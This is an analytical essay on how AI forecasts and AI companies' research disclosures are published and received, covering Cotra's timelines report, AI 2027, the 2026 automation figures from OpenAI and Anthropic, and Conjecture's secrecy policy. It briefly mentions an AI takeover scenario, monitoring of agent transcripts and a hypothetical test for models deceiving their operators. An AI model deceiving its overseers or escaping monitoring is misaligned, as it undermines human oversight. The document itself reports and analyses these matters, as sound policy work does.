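In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted a link in an online forum to her unfinished report on when somebody would build transformative AI. She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median estimate was about 2050.

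In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting only the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", that the report might contain errors, and that many of the numbers were still changing. She did not cite an information hazard as a reason, and anyone with the link could read the report. She also supplied the model as a computer program, and readers could use a forecasting platform to see what numbers other people would put in.

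Her worry about lost context was reasonable, because a graphic with "2050" on it does not show how wide the range of estimates was. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her model's estimate of the computation required covered about 22 orders of magnitude, which means the highest plausible figure was about ten thousand billion billion times the lowest.

Cotra's draft on AI timelines reached the readers she wanted, and more than a hundred later forum posts and comments link to it. One reviewer called it the best thing ever written on the subject and compared it to a proper climate model rather than a line extended from past temperatures. He thought everybody should start from her framework, although he expected AI sooner than she did. An open model is useful because people who disagree can change an assumption and see how the forecast changes, but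 this flexibility is also a weakness. After another reader adjusted the numbers and got a median around 2030, a critic asked whether people were choosing parameters to fit what they already believed. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

The main complaint about the draft is almost the reverse of the one Taylor faced. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later forum post written from MIRI's side of the argument, charges that a forecast of 30 years made the danger look too distant. Its author recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying that Cotra's report was representative of the foundation's view and that views like it would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but if it is right, the draft was treated as the foundation's view despite its disclaimer. A forecast from inside a major funder influences what gets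 funded, however carefully its author labels it, and a date that is too late can also do harm.

Readers of that post also discussed whether Open Philanthropy had held back a different report, which pointed to short timelines, until ChatGPT made the subject respectable. One commenter who had observed the research team rejected this, saying that its investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. That explanation seems more likely than concealment, although outsiders could not tell slow review from deliberate delay.

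Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* to reach as many influential readers as he could. The series of essays, about 165 pages long, appeared in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that AI systems would then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, and that the United States had to build it before China did. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming, and he wanted the government to understand it too.

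He also wanted the laboratories to share much less. He said they guarded their methods so poorly that they might as well hand them to the Chinese government, and that a stolen method could be worth as much as a far larger computing cluster. He cited Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement as a case where secrecy sent the German bomb project down the wrong path, though Park and colleagues have since cast doubt on that story. His call for secrecy is consistent with describing the race publicly, since such a description does not tell anyone how to train a model. But he assumed that the methods were the dangerous part to reveal. The history of OpenAI's founding suggests that describing what advanced AI could bring its developers can also be dangerous, and laboratory security cannot stop that idea from spreading.

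Ivanka Trump recommended the essays that September. Aschenbrenner also started an investment firm with the same name as the essays, so his forecast could also serve to attract investors, which does not make it insincere. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Gideon Futerman objected that presenting AI as a national contest that one side must win makes the contest more likely and cooperation harder. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. This resembles the government project Aschenbrenner had predicted, but the commission's subject was rivalry with China, and it could have reached the idea without him. He probably made the argument easier for officials to find and repeat.

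Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of the models, and the public learns late how advanced the AI has become. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everybody, and in the other, the company slows down and a small group of Americans ends up with great power.

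The group hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading, and believed that a concrete story would expose gaps that a general forecast can hide. It published its supporting forecasts with the story and offered prizes for different scenarios. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the story.

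Saffron Huang, an AI researcher, argued that presenting a frightening outcome as unavoidable helps to bring it about, and that the AI 2027 scenario obscured the points at which people could still act. A physicist who writes as "titotal" criticised the forecasts, arguing that the mathematics largely built in a rapid acceleration whatever data went into it. The title also encouraged the low-bandwidth sharing that Cotra had tried to prevent. Most of the group thought 2027 was about the most likely single year but expected, on balance, a somewhat later date, a distinction that few people who repeated the title would have noticed.

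Huang's charge would apply better to *Situational Awareness* than to *AI 2027*. Both describe a race between America and China, but in *AI 2027* the side that keeps racing loses everything. An official who believed that story would have a reason to seek an agreement, while one who believed *Situational Awareness* would have a reason to spend more. Neither effect has been measured, and a reader who already wanted to beat China could find support in either work. Still, someone deciding whether to publish a forecast can ask what a reader who believed all of it would do next, which often depends less on the predicted date than on the rest of the forecast.

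### When the companies publish the figures themselves

By 2026 outsiders could consult published evidence, rather than only anecdotes, on whether AI was speeding up AI research. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the company's code at more than 80%. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of how much of their research AI does.

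OpenAI was the first to publish, releasing *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September. The company announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using AI agents, which work through tasks on their own, for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In May the agents' total was still below the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by use, was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices customers pay.

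eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It also doesn't mean that research is going three or four times as fast. According to OpenAI's own figures, people had to step in at least once over the previous six months in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what agents produced. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had much more computing power than the year before, which could explain some of the increase.

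Anthropic followed on 17 September with the headline figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic worked out these figures from internal records such as Slack messages.

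The 26% figure is hard to interpret. If it is a share of working time, Claude does that share instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, then a 100-day project takes 74 days and research goes about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, because supervision takes time and experiments have to wait for computers, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. Governments mostly need to know whether the gain is modest or large, and the 26% figure is compatible with both.

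Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Outside reviewers can catch mistakes in such self-assessments. When METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. It asked for a bigger survey with finer-grained answers, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence but repeated these requests. The September index is at least the kind of evidence METR wanted,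 since it can show partial change. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', and these evaluators could check the index against the underlying records.

Rivals probably learned little about methods, because they already knew that agents were useful for research and neither company explained how to build better ones. They did learn about pace, and a company that sees its competitor's figure rise from 1% to 26% in half a year may decide that it has to move faster. However, models in which rivals can respond to one another suggest that restraint is easier when each can see what the others are doing, and these figures came out within weeks. They are of limited use for this, because a company could hold its automation steady while training a much stronger model, or the reverse.

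OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were publishing for the public's benefit. OpenAI wrote that people need to understand the likely course of AI to have a meaningful voice in it, and that the law should require companies to track such progress publicly. Anthropic wrote that the public needs more information "as the world considers slowing the pace" of development (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). It also urged other developers to publish similar measures (Yeni Şafak, *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend that OpenAI released its figures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

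Investors could read the same figures as good news. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeated the charge in June, when Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and, days later, suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown. A commercial motive gives a company a reason to prefer measures that rise quickly, though it doesn't make the figures false.

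Some of Anthropic's less flattering figures were more informative. Its monitoring flagged about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to a human. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. A company could raise its reported share by changing that rule, without doing any more for safety, so a published share is of little use unless the rule is published too.

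In the first weeks, politicians responded mostly to the executives' calls for a slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves.

The most useful disclosure for a government that did want to slow AI down was a detail in OpenAI's post. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-type models in one class of training runs fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had already been using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI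 concluded that computing power freed by a restriction will naturally be used for other research. A rule that pauses one model may therefore hardly slow a company's research overall, and an outsider who knew only that Astra was restricted could not have known how little the total had fallen.

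## Conjecture's written rules for secret research, 2022

MIRI explained in 2018 why it was keeping its research private, but said little about how this would work from day to day. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published its secrecy procedures almost in full. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started the company in March 2022 with five employees, and raised about $10 million that year, mostly from venture capitalists. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built language models and released them for anyone to use. Leahy said dangerous ideas had been hard to contain there because the group worked in public. He expected Conjecture to find ways to make AI more capable, since poor alignment often makes a model less useful. He wanted each release to be a deliberate decision because nobody can take one back.

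Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. It wanted people to be able to shame it if it broke its own rules. It also thought that organisations with similar rules could speak more freely to each other, because each would know what the other might repeat and to whom. Conjecture believed that in so small a field, the threat of a permanently ruined reputation would be enough to deter anyone from betraying such an agreement. It offered the policy as a draft for others to improve, and admitted that its own reviewers had disagreed about parts of it.

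### Who may know what

Conjecture's rules classed every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. A private project was open to particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another safety organisation. Conjecture advised its staff to use the private level sparingly, because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a loose group. The levels applied to whole projects where possible, because single ideas are hard to track. The company accepted that this would make some harmless material secret too.

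Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Leahy, the chief executive, was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. Staff were to share secrets by word of mouth where they could. The accompanying advice included warnings about the editing history of shared documents and about bragging to romantic partners.

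Anyone could ask for a new project to start as a secret, and Leahy had to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept at once. Any technical project that might conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as a secret. Before letting someone else in, a member had to consult the project leader and give the other members a chance to object. If one of them objected, Leahy decided. He could also veto someone all the members had accepted.

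Conjecture would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who deliberately leaked information. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, and would have to be open about his verdict with everybody who knew the secret. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes because it wanted to hear about them quickly. In one of its examples, an employee lets something slip in conversation and immediately realises it. The employee is to tell the project leader and the coordinator before asking the listeners to keep quiet. This is sensible because the listeners may only realise that the remark was important when they are hurriedly asked to keep quiet.

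Employees could say that they worked on secret projects, but nothing more. If asked directly, they were to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. Jessica Taylor had proposed something similar as an alternative to the rule she remembered at MIRI, which discouraged people from even asking. But the accompanying advice told staff that it was usually safer to avoid implying that they had hazardous information. Employees could follow both instructions by not bringing up that they had secrets, as long as they never denied it.

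Conjecture had also thought about the strain of secrecy, which Taylor's account of MIRI describes. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with their colleagues and spent much of that time talking about work. The company considered giving everyone some work that was not secret, and assigning each secret project a trusted person who would know only its outline and could offer emotional support, but it guaranteed neither. Two employees volunteered to listen to anybody who preferred not to confide in the founders. The motive was partly security, because a stressed or isolated person is more likely to reveal secrets.

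### Why interest in a published method can be a secret

The policy listed five kinds of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three were code that trains neural networks faster, new techniques for doing so, and new theories that lead to such techniques. The other two concerned methods that were already public. They were the fact that Conjecture had used a published method to speed up training, and the fact that it was interested in doing so. Conjecture explained that revealing either to outsiders would be an attention hazard, because it would draw more attention to the method.

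Such a hint could save a rival a lot of testing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 papers each claim a faster way to train networks, and that five of the methods work. A rival who tests them in random order will need about 17 tests, on average, to find one that works. If an employee of a competent company mentions the method it uses, the rival may need only one test.

But the rule also prevented useful conversations. An employee could not easily ask a method's inventor a question, or warn another safety group that the method had failed, without revealing that Conjecture had been interested in it. Such information would also be much more useful to others if it came from a frontier company. Larger companies had the staff and computing power to test published methods themselves, and had little reason to follow a new start-up's choices. The rule therefore makes more sense for OpenAI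 or Google DeepMind than it did for Conjecture.

Conjecture stated that the policy covered only hazards related to AGI capabilities and explicitly excluded risks to its public relations and reputation. This is a strength, since it rules out embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. It does less to rule out commercial motives. A faster way to train networks is a valuable trade secret for any AI company with investors, so Conjecture would usually have had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold one.

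The five examples were also the only guidance on what counts as hazardous. One reader objected that Conjecture had described how to handle dangerous ideas but not how to recognise them, which left the matter to the judgement of Leahy and the project leaders. Another asked what to do when discussing capabilities was the only way to convince a friend that AGI was near. The list does not cover this case, because it includes ways of training networks but not forecasts.

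### Thirty people and one secret

To explain why even its own staff should not know everything, Conjecture calculated how likely 30 people are to keep its secrets. If each keeps them all with probability *p*, the probability that all 30 do is *p*^30:

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with all its staff would leak. The percentages in the first column are illustrative, and the formula assumes that people leak independently. If colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that nobody leaks is higher, up to 95% in the middle row.

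The formula also assumes that everybody is equally reliable. Suppose instead that 27 of the 30 are 99.9% reliable and the other three only 60%. The chance that nobody leaks is again 21%, but it rises to 97% if those three never learn the secrets. Who knows a secret then matters much more than how many people know it. Conjecture would presumably reply that it could not tell who the three were. Its policy says that people are poor judges of how well they would keep a secret, and that it was impractical for the company to be perfectly selective when hiring people or assigning them to projects.

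Dividing secrets among small groups limits the damage from each leak more than it reduces the number of leaks. Suppose six projects have five members each, all of them 95% reliable, ignoring the coordinator. Each secret has a 77% chance of staying safe, but the chance that all six stay safe is 21%, the same as if all 30 people knew every secret. However, one careless person can reveal only one secret. The calculation also ignores that people may make fewer mistakes when they have only one secret to remember.

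The calculation has no time limit either, though according to the policy a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. People who leave a project still know what they learned there, so Conjecture planned to list former members separately when a project became secret. Because the number of people who know a secret can only grow, secrecy is better at delaying the spread of an idea than at preventing it.

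### What it takes to release a result

Under the policy, a secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and the approval of "a strong majority" of trusted outside advisers. Conjecture was considering the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as advisers. It did not say how many advisers there would be or how large a strong majority had to be.

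These rules protect against the unilateralist's curse, which leads to too many releases when any one holder can publish alone. But a veto for every holder reverses the problem. Suppose that a project has five members, that its result ought to be released, and that each member independently makes the mistake of refusing 10% of the time. The chance that all five agree is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

so the vetoes block 41% of the releases that should happen. If the coordinator has a veto too and is equally fallible, the figure is 47%.

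The requirement for outside approval blocks far fewer good releases because the approval doesn't have to be unanimous. If there are four advisers with the same error rate and three must approve, they would wrongly block about 5% of good releases. A simple majority vote among the five members would wrongly block less than 1%.

Unanimity has an advantage when a result is dangerous. If each member wrongly approves a dangerous release 10% of the time, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases, while a majority does so in slightly less than 1%. If safe and dangerous results are equally common, unanimity is the better rule only when a wrong release does at least 47 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Conjecture thought that leaks could be catastrophic, so it might have accepted that ratio. But five people who work on the same project are likely to miss the same danger, so requiring all of them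 to agree adds much less protection than it would if they erred independently. Advisers from outside the project are more likely to notice what its members have missed.

A refusal would also do less harm if somebody had to reconsider it later. The policy provided for a quarterly review, in which staff would discuss the rules and project leaders would check that the access documents were current. It did not require anyone to ask whether each project still needed to be secret. A project normally became secret at one person's request, and could stay secret indefinitely if anyone objected to disclosing it.

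### The objections in the comments

The longest comment came from somebody at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who found the document thoughtful but worried about the release rules because consensus decisions are slow and consulting outside advisers can stretch days into months. The commenter wanted one person to own each decision, perhaps subject to a veto by some minimum number of colleagues, and advisers to promise an answer within a month.

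The same commenter expected the coordinator to become a bottleneck, since researchers would avoid bothering a busy chief executive to ask who they could talk to, and would miss help that others might have given. The commenter proposed deadlines: the same day for a question about sharing private work, two days for a new collaborator on a secret project, and five working days for a first opinion on changing a project's level. Conjecture had partly answered this complaint in its example of an employee who meets someone with an idea related to a secret project and may not get another chance to talk. The employee must still follow the process, and Conjecture calls the delay "a feature and not a bug". This is a good defence of pausing for thought, but not of leaving a request unanswered. The deadlines would have kept the pause while limiting the wait.

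Another objection was that Leahy would find it hard to think about strategy because nobody he could talk to would know all the secrets he knew. The commenter suggested that two people should know every secret. Conjecture had named Alfour, Black and a fourth colleague as successors, but this did not give Leahy anyone to talk to in the meantime. By the kind of calculation Conjecture used, a second coordinator would have added little risk. If five members and one coordinator are each 95% reliable, a secret has a 74% chance of staying safe, and adding a second coordinator lowers this to 70%.

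A reader on another forum worried that poorer communication inside the company could do more harm than the leaks it prevented. The policy did allow for this risk. It stated that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because they stimulate other people's thinking. Employees could freely discuss an idea if it would help alignment and had only a very small chance of advancing capabilities. But the policy also told them to assume the worst when in doubt, and researchers are often in doubt. The rules' effect on conversation would therefore have depended largely on how confident employees were in their own judgement.

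One reader noticed that a secret became harder to release as more people learned it, because they all had to agree. If all 30 employees knew a secret and each wrongly refused 10% of the time, the chance that they would all agree to make it private to Conjecture would be only 4%, even though they all knew it already. The reader called this a minor bug. Conjecture could have fixed it by letting the coordinator settle disagreements, as he already did when a member objected to adding a new person.

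### What became of the policy

One commenter asked Conjecture to report after six months on how the rules were working. Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, published in November 2022, says that the rules were binding on all employees, but does not say how many projects were secret, how long decisions took or whether anything had leaked. It reports that many people had praised the policy, but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such rules privately. Anthropic had a formal review procedure for hazardous research, but had not published its rules in as much detail. The hope that shared rules would let organisations trust one another was therefore largely unfulfilled.

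In the same review, the company admitted that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It thought it had spent too long polishing its posts and planned to publish faster, except when the information was hazardous. It had learned from talking to other interpretability researchers that many short experiments went unpublished even though others would find them useful. Much of what safety groups fail to share is probably work like this, which secrecy rules do not affect.

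In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They judged most of its public research to be low quality, but noted that other work might be secret under the policy. By then the company had turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in limited, human-like ways, and had withheld many of the details. The critics said this made the plan hard to evaluate and suggested showing the details to a few trusted researchers, which Conjecture's rules already allowed. The company admitted it had made little progress, so its secret work in 2022 is unlikely to have included a breakthrough that would have changed the critics' view.

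The critics also argued that the policy gave Leahy even more power than the head of a technology company usually has. Employees who did not know what their colleagues were doing could not judge the company's strategy, or tell whether it was adding to the danger from AI. The critics were unsure how serious this was in practice. They doubted that the rules would survive commercial pressure, because Leahy or a majority of the owners could abolish them. Conjecture rejected the assessment as one-sided and offered to debate its strategy in public, but did not address the policy in its reply.

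Publishing the rules gave outsiders only a limited way to hold Conjecture accountable. They could have shamed the company for a leak they noticed, but they could not have known if it kept harmless results secret, ignored its advisers or used safety as an excuse to protect a product. They would have learned more if Conjecture had published a yearly count of requests to release results, with the number refused and the average delay. These figures need not have revealed what any project was about.

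A revised version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the release rule but identifies Leahy's successors by job title instead of by name. It drops the names of the proposed advisers and an earlier promise to write better guidelines on which projects should be secret. The original post was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, though this doesn't show that anyone was still following the rules. Like MIRI's leaders, Leahy has moved from private research to public persuasion. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. ControlAI campaigns for international bans on developing such systems, according to CEOInterviews' *Connor Leahy*, a page that collects his public appearances.

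## How the leading AI companies decide which research to publish

None of the largest AI companies has published secrecy rules as detailed as Conjecture's. Outsiders have to rely on company statements, emails that emerged in lawsuits, and the accounts of current and former staff to work out how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose what to publish. OpenAI's history is the easiest to follow, because the company first promised openness and then had to explain why it was becoming more secretive.

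### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI's founders never planned to release everything. In a 2015 email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested having an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Around the end of that year, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander that criticised open AI research, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, restated the essay's argument in an email of 2 January 2016, reproduced by the website Internal Tech Emails. In his summary, if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, OpenAI would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI by giving everything away.

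Sutskever concluded in an email to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it. Sutskever also called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, so OpenAI's early openness was partly self-interested. But its leaders already had a safety reason for becoming less open when they were still years away from having a product to protect, which makes that reason more credible.

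OpenAI disclosed its plan to publish less in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. When MIRI announced a similar policy that November, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that OpenAI was still in the early stages of publishing less. He told Axios that MIRI's step was useful, if only because others would see the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*).

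OpenAI made its first conspicuous attempt to withhold some of its work in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, and feared that people would use it to produce misinformation. It described the research in a paper but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the company released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million on 20 August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

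By August, OpenAI knew of at least five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his own version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a full-sized copy that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This is close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint made no difference once somebody else decided to publish. The copy appeared six months after OpenAI's announcement, so withholding the full model delayed the spread of something similar by about that long.

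The delay did let OpenAI measure how much more convincing each version was before it released the next. In its November *GPT-2* announcement, OpenAI reported a survey by Cornell University researchers on how credible people found the model's text. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774 million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. By this measure, the full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. Other developers had also released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give others a complete example of a staged release.

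OpenAI's August report found no malicious use of the versions available by then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. This could mean that the staged release worked or that there was little to prevent. Altman now leans towards the second explanation. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, he says in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the fears about GPT-2 were overblown in hindsight, but led OpenAI to adopt "iterative deployment", its strategy of releasing increasingly capable systems step by step. He also reserves the right to change course if resilience later seems more important than giving people access.

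Some people suspected that OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 model for commercial reasons. OpenAI set up a for-profit division weeks after announcing GPT-2, and Synced (2019) quotes a software engineer who thought this explained the decision. The suspicion doesn't fit GPT-2 well, because OpenAI released the full model for free before the end of the year. It fits later models such as GPT-3 better, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and never released the model itself.

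Releasing a model can also be a competitive tactic, so a company's decision to publish doesn't prove that it is acting in the public interest. In an October 2022 email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do so before the rival company Stability or anyone else did, and he thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

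OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was then the more important reason, although he expected safety to matter more later. He had recommended such secrecy in 2016, and OpenAI's charter had not mentioned competition as a reason for it.

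### What staff say about the present rules

*On closed-door AI safety research* collects several accounts of how OpenAI treats safety research, which appear to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it published most of its work on extreme risks and that he felt no pressure to stop. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on a few projects when his research drew attention to such risks.

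These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because French-Owen was describing work that mostly concerned practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, while Gao was talking only about extreme risks. Gao also warned that an average colleague trying to do his work might not feel as free as he did. A former policy researcher said that approval had become harder to get over the years, and that papers were much harder to publish if they described a problem without a solution. If that is right, making such papers harder to publish is bad for safety, because outsiders can't help solve a problem they haven't heard of.

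Anthropic has said it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the essay's author that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, but that it did not publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", although teams considered whether a result was useful enough to justify the effort of writing it up. Both accounts are anonymous and neither describes a paper that Anthropic refused to release, so they are better evidence of the intended policy than of how Anthropic applies it under pressure.

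Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models with some passages redacted, including the February 2026 report that METR reviewed. A redaction can matter more than an unpublished paper, because the missing passage may be a step in the argument that a model is safe. Most readers then have to rely on a reviewer who has seen the full text to judge whether the argument is sound.

The most specific information about Google DeepMind comes from an April 2025 Financial Times investigation. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several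 staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing Google's original transformer papers now.

According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind argued that the changes reduced wasted effort because researchers learned early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. The embargo has an advantage over the rules at MIRI and Conjecture because it ends. But six months suits a commercial purpose better than a safety one. It is long enough to put an idea into a product before rivals can copy it, but a dangerous method would usually be just as dangerous six months later unless somebody used the time to prepare a defence.

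Former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back research that made Google's models look weaker than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Competition easily explains the first decision but explains the second less well, since bad news about OpenAI would normally help Google. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid helping attackers or starting a quarrel, or it may have had another reason.

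DeepMind's research has since moved further towards Google's commercial needs. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google was overhauling the research strategy that had made DeepMind a leading laboratory. It also reported that most of the people who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had been reassigned within a year (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). If scientists move from open-ended research to products, DeepMind will probably publish less even if its rules stay the same.

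Companies can also be slow to release safety information about models that people already use. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a complaint that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timetable. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. The effect of disclosure rules therefore depends a good deal on who defines words such as "frontier" and "deployed".

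### Why a company might hoard safety research

"On closed-door AI safety research" suggests that some of this silence may be safety hoarding. If so, the blame would lie mainly with executives, lawyers and communications staff, not the researchers. The essay speculates openly about motives, but its suggestions are specific enough to assess.

A company might withhold its safety methods from rivals so that it is known as the only safe developer. This motive is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that leaks data or cheats at a task, but one commenter pointed out that it works poorly for catastrophic risks. A customer who switches to a safer supplier bears the whole burden of switching but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, because the reduction in risk benefits everyone. A customer who did care about humanity as a whole would also have reason to reward a company for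 sharing its methods. Reputation is therefore a stronger motive for withholding ordinary reliability work than work on extreme risks, although a method can serve both purposes.

Future regulation could be a stronger motive for withholding research. Suppose two companies expect a law in two years requiring them to show that their models do not deceive their operators, and one has already found a good test for deception. If it publishes the test, both will be ready for the law, but if it doesn't, its rival may have to delay a product. The public would prefer publication, because both companies could then use the test during the two years before the law takes effect.

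A company might also hide a safety method because it doesn't want to use it. If the method makes every answer cost twice as much, critics who read about it will ask why the company hasn't adopted it. The essay compares this with General Motors, which knew that faulty ignition switches could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags, but took a decade to recall about 2.5 million vehicles. GM paid compensation for 124 deaths. The comparison is imperfect because GM was hiding a defect in its own cars, while an AI company might be hiding a remedy that its competitors could also use.

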